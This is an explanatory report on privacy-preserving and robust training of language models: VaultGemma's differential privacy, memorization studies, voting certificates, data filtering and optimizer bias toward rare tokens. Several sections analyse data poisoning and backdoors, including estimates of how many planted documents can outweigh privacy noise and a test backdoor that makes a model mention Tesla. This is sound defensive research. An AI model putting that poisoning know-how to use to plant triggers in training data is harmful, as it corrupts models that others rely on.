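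### How Google trained VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest open-weight language model trained privately from the start. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as its earlier Gemma 2 27B, mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles.

Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips. The average batch had about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens, more than a hundred times the batch used for OPEN-1B. The team cut the sequence length to 1,024 tokens partly to make such large batches feasible.

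Such large batches are necessary because the amount of noise does not depend on the batch size. In units of the clipping limit, VaultGemma's training added noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 to each coordinate of the summed gradients. Across about a billion parameters, the noise vector is about 19,400 units long. If all 518,000 gradients pointed the same way, their sum could be 518,000 units long and would easily stand out from the noise. The sum for a batch of 4,000 sequences could be at most 4,000 units long, and the noise would swamp it.

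The length of the noise vector also grows with the square root of the number of parameters. This probably helps explain why McKenna and colleagues found that, for a given amount of compute, the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. They trained versions of BERT with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They also found that more compute sometimes gave almost no improvement unless the dataset or the privacy budget grew too.

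The same figures give a rough idea of whether 250 planted sequences could outweigh the noise. Each sequence appeared in about four batches on average, so it could pull the model in a chosen direction by about 4 units in total. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so by the end of training its standard deviation in that direction was about 194 units. About 48 sequences pulling in the same direction would match that standard deviation, and 250 would pull about five times as far. This calculation ignores the learning-rate schedule, Adam's rescaling and the way an example's gradient shrinks as the model learns it. Still, it suggests that the lack of a guarantee at 250 sequences reflects a real vulnerability.

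### What VaultGemma learned and what it repeats

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. The table gives scores in percent.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge, harder science questions | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
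| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA, everyday physics | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA, social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 on every benchmark, by 3 points on social situations and by 29 on trivia. Trivia questions often depend on facts that few documents contain, so capping each sequence's influence should lower trivia scores the most. GPT-2 XL's score on the harder science questions looks too high, since it is above Gemma 3's, while its score on the easier ones is 20 points below Gemma 3's.

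In *VaultGemma*, the blog post announcing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put private training roughly five years behind ordinary training. Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, also lists a "utility gap for privacy" among the model's limitations. But comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the effect of privacy, because Gemma 3 was trained on a different data mixture.

Google tested whether VaultGemma had memorized its training data, which gives some indirect evidence about planted text. The team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some passages.

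VaultGemma does reproduce some text that occurs in many sequences. Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B, which is about twice VaultGemma's size, and 10.7 percent for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 percent.

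The number of times each passage occurred in VaultGemma's training data is unknown, but the result fits the theory. The cap applies to each sequence separately, so repetition weakens its protection. Backdoor attacks also rely on repetition, because every planted document contains the same trigger. Sinha and McKenna likewise write that VaultGemma essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many.

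### Factual accuracy under privacy

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how this affects the factual accuracy of what models write. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. Another language model split the text into individual claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the real article supported.

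| Model | Science articles | AI articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 39.5 | 43.2 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.4 | 51.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50.3 | 49.4 | 28.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 39.1 | 27.7 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same mixture as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters, scored about 11 points higher on science and 6 points higher on AI. GPT-2 XL did as well as VaultGemma on science, even though it is from 2019 and the articles date from after 2020. GPT-2 XL could have learned about many of the topics from older text, but VaultGemma had probably trained on the articles themselves.

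Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that included the science and AI articles.

| GPT-J | Science articles | AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 32.9 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 56.1 | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuned with a budget of 16 | 53.6 | 33.8 |
| Fine-tuned with a budget of 8 | 53.5 | 31.6 |

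Private fine-tuning kept less than half of the gain on science and little or none of it on AI, where most of the subjects were new to the model. In one example, the model with a privacy budget of 16 described AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, as a first-person shooter game. The model trained without privacy was also wrong, but it described scientific software. Human raters also judged the private model's claims to be less accurate in the better articles, and found fewer of them supported by the source.

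Noise may not explain the whole difference, because the ordinary run also made almost 400 times as many updates as each private run. The ordinary run used batches of 8 sequences for 15 passes through the data, while the private runs used batches of 4,096 for 20 passes. Ramesh and colleagues partly compensated by scaling up each private update.

Average loss predicted these errors poorly. The private model had lower perplexity than the ordinary one on many science topics, but its articles were less accurate overall. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more tokens. This can make a model write a false statement where it might otherwise have written a true one, instead of leaving out what it failed to learn.

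### Clipping without noise

Ramesh and colleagues used invented facts to separate the effects of the cap's two components. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on 30 statements about imaginary places, such as one naming a capital city. In each pass, some facts appeared once and others 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times. They counted a group of facts as learned if the model gave the correct answers an average probability of at least one half.

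Every run clipped each example's gradient to the same maximum length, and only the amount of noise varied. Without noise, the pretrained GPT-2 learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. With the least noise, which gave a very loose budget of 1,311, it learned a fact only if the fact appeared at least 7 or 30 times per pass; the paper gives both figures. At a budget of 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even those repeated 60 times. A GPT-2 that started from random weights needed 30 repetitions at the loosest budget and learned none of the facts at stricter ones.

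Clipping alone therefore didn't stop the model from learning rare facts in this test; the noise did. This is good news for developers who want to clip each example's gradient without seeking a formal guarantee. But a model learns an invented fact the same way it learns a planted falsehood, so if it can still learn a correct fact shown 15 times in total under clipping, it should also learn a false one shown equally often.

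The facts were rare only by the standards of a tiny data set. Each pass contained 580 examples, so a fact that appeared once made up 0.17 percent of them. In a web corpus, a fact can be millions of times rarer.

In the GPT-2 test, the noise was also much stronger relative to the gradients than in VaultGemma's training, because the batches held only 64 examples. Ramesh and colleagues froze the embeddings, which left about 85 million parameters to train if the model was the smallest GPT-2. With that many parameters and a privacy budget of 13, the noise vector would be about 100 times as long as the largest possible sum of the clipped gradients. In VaultGemma's training, the largest possible sum was 27 times as long as the noise. This is how VaultGemma could learn many facts with a stricter budget of 2. The privacy budget alone doesn't determine how often a fact must appear, and the thresholds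 from the GPT-2 test don't apply to large runs.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

A developer can also limit each example's influence without adding noise. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapt a voting method from image classification. They divide the fine-tuning data into separate parts, train one copy of the model on each part, and have the copies vote on every token. A planted example is in only one part, so it can corrupt only one copy. For their proof, they make the worst-case assumption that one planted example gives the attacker full control of that copy's vote.

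Each corrupted copy can switch its vote from the leading token to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The result is safe against k planted examples if the leading token is ahead by at least 2k + 1 votes. If 15 of 20 copies vote for one token and three for the next, the gap is 12 and the result is safe against five planted examples.

Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability, meaning that no token of the answer can change. This requirement is often stricter than necessary because many changes are harmless, so they also define validity, which means that an attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful token or phrase. Suppose 11 copies start an answer with "Sorry", nine with "I" and none with "Sure". One planted example can produce a tie between the first two, so the certificate for stability is zero. But the attacker must corrupt eight copies for "Sure" to win outright.

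The largest test used 500 copies of a billion-parameter model, each trained on 100 examples to choose which software tool to call. For the median test question, an attacker would need to change at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples to change the tool the copies chose by vote. The maximum for 500 copies is 250, so the vote must have been almost unanimous. This protection grows in proportion to the number of copies, unlike the privacy bound, which weakens exponentially with the number of planted examples.

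The copies together chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare this with a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much accuracy the method loses. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics chip, up from 0.3 seconds. Running all the copies in parallel would restore the speed but would need hundreds of times as much hardware. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but it lowered accuracy to 54 percent and the median certificate to 163.

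Certificates for longer answers were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker divided Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons among 20 copies of the model, so a stability certificate can cover at most nine planted comparisons. The table shows how often the first token of an answer was guaranteed not to change, and the average number of tokens for which an attacker provably couldn't make the model follow a chosen harmful answer.

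| Model | First token stable, 1 planted | First token stable, 9 planted | Tokens protected, 1 planted | Tokens protected, 9 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 20.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 25.4 | 8.6 |

A run-off between the two leading tokens raised first-token stability to 42–62 percent with nine planted comparisons. But even with a single planted comparison, only about the first eight tokens of an answer were certain to stay the same.

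They also tested a backdoor attack that planted about 10 percent of the comparisons, far too many for any certificate to cover. When the trigger was present, OLMo-1B's rate of mentioning the company Tesla rose by 48.9 percentage points with one model and by only 5.7 with 20 copies voting. Voting may not explain the whole difference, because each copy may also have learned the backdoor less well. Each copy trained for 250 steps instead of 5,000 and, if the planted comparisons were spread evenly, saw only a twentieth of them. Backdoors depend more on the number of planted examples than on their share.

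All these certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning or preference training. If the base model already contains a backdoor, every copy inherits it, and all the copies may vote for the planted response.

Extending the method to pretraining would require hundreds of separate base models, because a certificate against 250 planted documents needs at least 501. Splitting VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens equally would give each model 26 billion, enough for about 1.3 billion parameters at the ratio Souly and colleagues used. Rare facts could also lose the vote, since a fact found in 100 documents reaches at most 100 of the 501 models. The correct answer can still win if the other models' answers are split, but with 100 votes against 20 for the most popular wrong answer, the certificate covers only 39 planted documents.

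## What is lost when rare but correct examples are discounted

When many kinds of example occur only once in the training data, a model must learn each one individually to be as accurate as possible, even though some of them are mistakes. In tests on image and text classifiers, removing such examples lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Developers' filters for web text remove some dialects more often than standard English, yet strict filtering still raises average scores at ordinary training budgets. Researchers have tested few of the possible remedies.

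### Why accurate models have to memorize

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how far a model has memorized the label of a training example as the difference between two probabilities:

memorization = P(model gives the recorded label, trained with the example) − P(the same, trained without it)

A typical photograph of a cat scores near 0, because the other cats in the data are enough for the model to label it correctly. A photograph of a cat that looks like a frog may score near 1. An example can score high only if a model that has not yet trained on it assigns its label a low probability, and these are the examples that trimmed and redescending losses discount.

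Feldman assumes that the data contain many kinds of example, each with one correct label. The learner doesn't know how common each kind is, and often can't work out the label of one kind from the others. If all the recorded labels are correct, the theorem implies that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + c·m

where m is the expected number of examples that occur once in the training data and that the trained model still gets wrong. The constant c is the average frequency, in the population, of a kind that occurs once in the training data. It is large enough to matter when the data have a long tail, meaning many kinds of correct example that each occur only a few times.

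Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 examples drawn from a population in which common kinds of examples make up 80 percent. Another 10 percent consists of 100 uncommon kinds, each with a frequency of one in 1,000, and the last 10 percent consists of 10,000 very rare kinds, each with a frequency of one in 100,000. On average, 37 uncommon kinds and 99 very rare kinds will occur exactly once in the training set. If the model ignores these 136 examples and gets their kinds wrong, its error rate rises by 3.7 percentage points because of the uncommon kinds and by 0.1 points because of the very rare ones. Ignoring nearly three quarters of these examples therefore barely affects accuracy, but the model can't tell which ones matter because it has seen each kind only once.

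Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17 percent of the examples are then the only ones of their kind. In a problem with ten classes, ignoring these examples raises the error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15 percent.

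The argument still holds if some labels are wrong. When a kind occurs only once, its recorded label is the only direct evidence about it, so the learner should predict that label as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. Feldman shows that the error added by ignoring the example is proportional to the difference between the probability that its label is right and the probability of the most likely alternative. With two classes and 20 percent wrong labels among these examples, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so ignoring them adds 60 percent as much error as it would with perfect labels. If someone mislabels an example of a common kind, the other examples reveal the mistake, and memorizing the wrong label can do harm. A robust loss is therefore much safer for common kinds than for kinds that occur once.

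The theorem probably overstates the harm of discounting rare examples when a foundation model can infer the answer from other data, as with the plural of a rare but regular noun. It applies more fully to arbitrary facts, such as the name of a village's first mayor. VaultGemma's low trivia scores are consistent with this.

### Removing memorized examples and retraining

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on photographs. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70 percent of the data, and scored how strongly each image was memorized by comparing the networks trained on it with the rest. About 32 percent of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The removal did more harm even though it also deleted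 some errors, since the highest-scoring images included mislabeled and ambiguous ones as well as unusual correct ones.

The difference of 0.8 points is modest for a third of the data. In CIFAR-100, the effect was much more concentrated. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a single training image raised the chance of labeling a particular test image correctly by at least 15 points. The training images in these pairs made up at most 2 percent of the data.

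| CIFAR-100 test images | All training data | Without the training images in these pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 in these pairs | 72.1% | 45.4% |

Nearly all of the lost accuracy was on those 888 images, and 774 of them depended on a single training image.

These figures exaggerate what an ordinary filter would do, because Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their effect on the same test images. The strongest effects came mostly from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session, although more than 80 percent of the pairs had weaker effects. Both data sets are also mostly correctly labeled. Trimming did raise accuracy in Shen and Sanghavi's tests with many wrong labels, so whether it helps or hurts depends on how many of the unusual examples are errors.

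Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ran similar tests on text with DistilBERT, a small language model. On sentences from movie reviews, removing the most memorized 30 percent of the training data lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30 percent. Removing the most memorized examples also lowered accuracy more than random removal did on two other tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and sorting questions and answers by topic.

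The most memorized reviews tended to express an opinion indirectly. In the most memorized tenth of negative sentences, 36 percent of the phrases were positive, compared with 23 percent for all negative sentences. In the test of whether one sentence follows from another, one highly memorized example depended on the fact that an iPod is an mp3 player, a pair of terms that appeared only once in the training data. A loss that discounts improbable labels would discount these examples along with the errors.

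Zheng and Jiang estimated memorization with influence functions instead of retraining. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, warn that such estimates often agree poorly with retraining in deep networks. The removal results don't depend on exact estimates, because Zheng and Jiang retrained the model after each removal, five times per setting.

### Combining features that each occurred once

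A rare example may also help with inputs that look very different from it. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, analyze linear models in which each example combines a few features, and the model can learn a feature's value from a single appearance. Suppose an example contains one new feature and several common ones, which the model has learned add up to 5. If the answer is 8, the new feature must be worth 3. If a second example shows in the same way that another new feature is worth 2, the model can handle an input that contains both, although no training example did.

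Ten such features form 45 possible pairs, and discarding one training example spoils nine of them. Mislabeling that example would spoil the same nine, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that memorizing mislabeled rare data can do harm.

One experiment trained networks to add up the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets, each of which appeared once in training. Each test input contained two of these characters. Networks that processed each image separately and then combined the results had a test loss of 0.14 to 0.18 if they had memorized the training data. Strong weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero, raised the test loss to between 0.64 and 2.87, although the training loss stayed at 0.05 or below. A network that processed all three images together had a test loss of about 23 in both cases, so the benefit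 of memorization depends on the architecture.

This is only indirect evidence about trimming, because weight decay is not a robust loss. But it shows that a model can lose the ability to combine rare features while its training loss barely changes.

### What filters remove from text

Perplexity filters can remove correct text along with errors. For code-completion data, *SynthCoder* (2025) discards the 5 percent of examples with the highest perplexity because they contain more errors, and the 5 percent with the lowest because the model has already learned them. In web text, the high-perplexity group can include correct text in an uncommon dialect.

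In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined how data filtering affects African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. They compared 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, including one based on perplexity. Most were more likely to keep the English typical of White Americans than African American Language, especially in texts from social media or song lyrics.

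In the C4 web corpus, filtering with a list of banned words removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those that a classifier identified as African American Language. Across corpora, the share of such documents ranged from 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, to 0.18 percent in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2.

These shares are rough, because when native speakers checked C4 documents that the classifier had selected, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Keeping everything wouldn't guarantee good data, because Deas and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the dialect texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to generate and may reinforce stereotypes.

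The research on these filters measured what they remove, but did not compare models trained with and without that text. Feldman and Zhang's results suggest that accuracy would fall most on the dialect of the removed text, but a direct test would require models that differ only in the filter.

Language models learn rare words poorly even with the ordinary loss. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 16 small models, trained on 10 or 100 million words, could recognize which of two sentences used a word correctly. Accuracy on word meaning was 32 points lower for rare words than for common ones after training on 10 million words, and 29 points lower after 100 million. The training data contained the information needed, since the test included only questions that a much larger model could answer after seeing one sentence from the training set. Models that scored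 similarly on common words differed much more on rare ones, so an average score could easily hide the effect of a robust loss.

### When filtering still helps

Discarding text often raises average scores, particularly when the training budget is limited. For German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over a small, strictly filtered collection consistently beat one pass over a larger, less filtered one. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) matched a multilingual baseline's performance with as little as 15 percent of its tokens.

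The advantage of filtering may not last as compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. They trained models of several sizes for many passes over each version and measured loss on curated, mainly English text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters, but models with 330 million or more eventually did best when trained on the raw text. About 72 percent of the raw tokens were in documents that failed the English filter, so the models evidently learned something useful about good English from text that a developer would normally discard.

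When Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words in random order, the 330-million-parameter model eventually improved with every amount except the largest, which was eight times the original data. A scrambled document still shows which topics go together.

For the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that training without a filter could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which is about three million times the compute used for VaultGemma, counted the same way. Filtering should therefore remain worthwhile for most training runs for some time. Their results are also of limited use for judging poisoning, since they note that false text that looks just like good text could still do harm and that they found little of it in the web data.

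Average scores hide losses on small groups. Suppose a dialect makes up 0.1 percent of a test, and a filter lowers accuracy on it from 70 to 40 percent but raises accuracy on everything else by half a percentage point. The average still rises by 0.47 points.

### Optimizers already underestimate rare tokens

A robust loss may add to an optimizer bias that makes models underestimate rare tokens. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) traces this bias to the running estimate of gradient size in Adam and similar methods. On most steps a rare token is absent, and a small gradient lowers its logit. When the token appears, a large gradient raises it. Under plain gradient descent, these updates balance when the token's predicted probability equals its frequency. Adam's running estimate jumps when the token appears, which shrinks the upward step, and then falls during the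 long gap that follows, which enlarges the downward steps.

The size of the bias depends on how quickly the optimizer forgets old gradients, a setting called β₂. In a simplified model with one token that appears every N steps, the token's probability settles at roughly this multiple of its frequency:

κ/[2(e^(κ/2) − 1)], where κ = N(1 − β₂)

With the common setting β₂ = 0.95, a token that appears every 20 steps ends up at 77 percent of its true frequency, one that appears every 100 steps at 22 percent, and one that appears every 200 steps at 3 percent. A lower learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the upward and downward updates by the same factor.

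Kar also trained a small language model on synthetic data with known probabilities. The table shows the results for rare tokens, converted to percentages. A token counts as rare if it is expected less than once in 20 batches. AMSGrad and Coupled Adam are variants of Adam that change the running estimate.

| Optimizer | Typical probability of rare tokens, relative to their frequency | Divergence from the true distribution |
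|---|---|---|
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 7% | 0.228 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | 94% | 0.159 |
| AMSGrad, β₂ = 0.95 | 87% | 0.124 |
| Coupled Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 84% | 0.124 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 80% | 0.094 |

Plain gradient descent has no such bias in theory, so its 80 percent reflects unfinished training. Only the first row shows a clear effect.

The problem should be much smaller in large pretraining runs. With 4.7 million tokens per batch, as in OPEN-1B, a token appears less than once every 20 steps only if it is rarer than about one in 94 million. With 4,096 tokens per batch, which is more typical of fine-tuning, the threshold is about one in 82,000. Kar does not settle whether the effect is measurable in large models.

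Redescending losses have a similar bias against rare tokens, even without Adam. Minimizing the loss (1 − p^α)/α makes each token's probability proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1/(1 − α). If one of two possible continuations occurs 1 percent of the time, it gets a probability of about 0.6 percent at α = 0.1 and only 0.01 percent at α = 0.5. Kar did not test this loss with Adam, but putting it into Kar's simplified model suggests that the two biases compound. If Adam alone would halve a rare token's probability, then with the α = 0.5 loss, Adam would cut the already reduced probability to a quarter of its value.

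### Possible remedies

Developers can reduce the optimizer's part of the bias by raising β₂, using larger batches or switching to one of the variants in the table. Kar's tests support raising β₂ and switching variants, though only in small models. Preventing the loss itself from discounting rare examples is harder.

Developers could weight examples by their source instead of their loss. A strange but correct fact in a trusted encyclopedia would then keep its full weight. However, an attacker who edited the encyclopedia would benefit too, and some groups' writing appears mostly in sources that a developer might trust less, such as social media. None of the studies above compares source weights with a robust loss, so this remedy is essentially untested.

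Another way to avoid discarding good examples is to have a model judge quality directly. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) tested this with several small raters, keeping a document only if all of them scored it above a threshold. In Spanish, the looser of two thresholds kept over 9 percent more tokens than a rule-based filter and still produced better training results. But the stricter threshold did even better on average, so the same method can also justify discarding more. A rater that gives higher scores to educational prose may also make the same mistakes as the filter it replaces.

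People can check a sample of what a filter discards. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers judge 1,054 texts, and the judges mostly agreed on which ones contained features of the dialect but hardly agreed on which were stereotyped or appropriate for a model to write. Checking everything is impractical for a large corpus. Reading the 260,000 documents discarded in the earlier trimming example would take about 4,300 hours at a minute each. Reading a random sample of 1,000 would estimate the share of good documents to within about 3 percentage points, but the good documents outside the sample would stay discarded.

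Disagreement between models might help to sort the discarded examples automatically. A survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, describes earlier work in which separately trained models gave more consistent answers on valid rare examples than on outliers. Feldman's learner has only a single data set, so it lacks this evidence. The comparison requires several models, however, and they may also agree on planted text if it is in all their training data. Substitutes for full retraining that use less compute can fail badly. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of their CIFAR-100 network, they found 38 memorized examples, compared with 18,099 under full retraining.

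Delaying trimming until late in training would give the model time to learn rare examples before the loss starts to discount them. Zhang and Sabuncu advise against using their truncated loss from the start, which supports a short delay. A long delay also gives the model time to memorize errors, so Shen and Sanghavi chose which examples to keep after short training runs.

In single-pass pretraining, delaying trimming protects only the documents that the model sees before trimming begins, including any planted ones. Suppose an attacker has spread 250 documents evenly through the data, and trimming catches every planted document once it starts. If trimming starts after 80 percent of training, the model has already seen 200 of them, twice the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in tests by Souly and colleagues. To let through no more than 100, trimming would have to start by the 40 percent mark,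 and the model would then see most of the rare but correct documents with trimming on.
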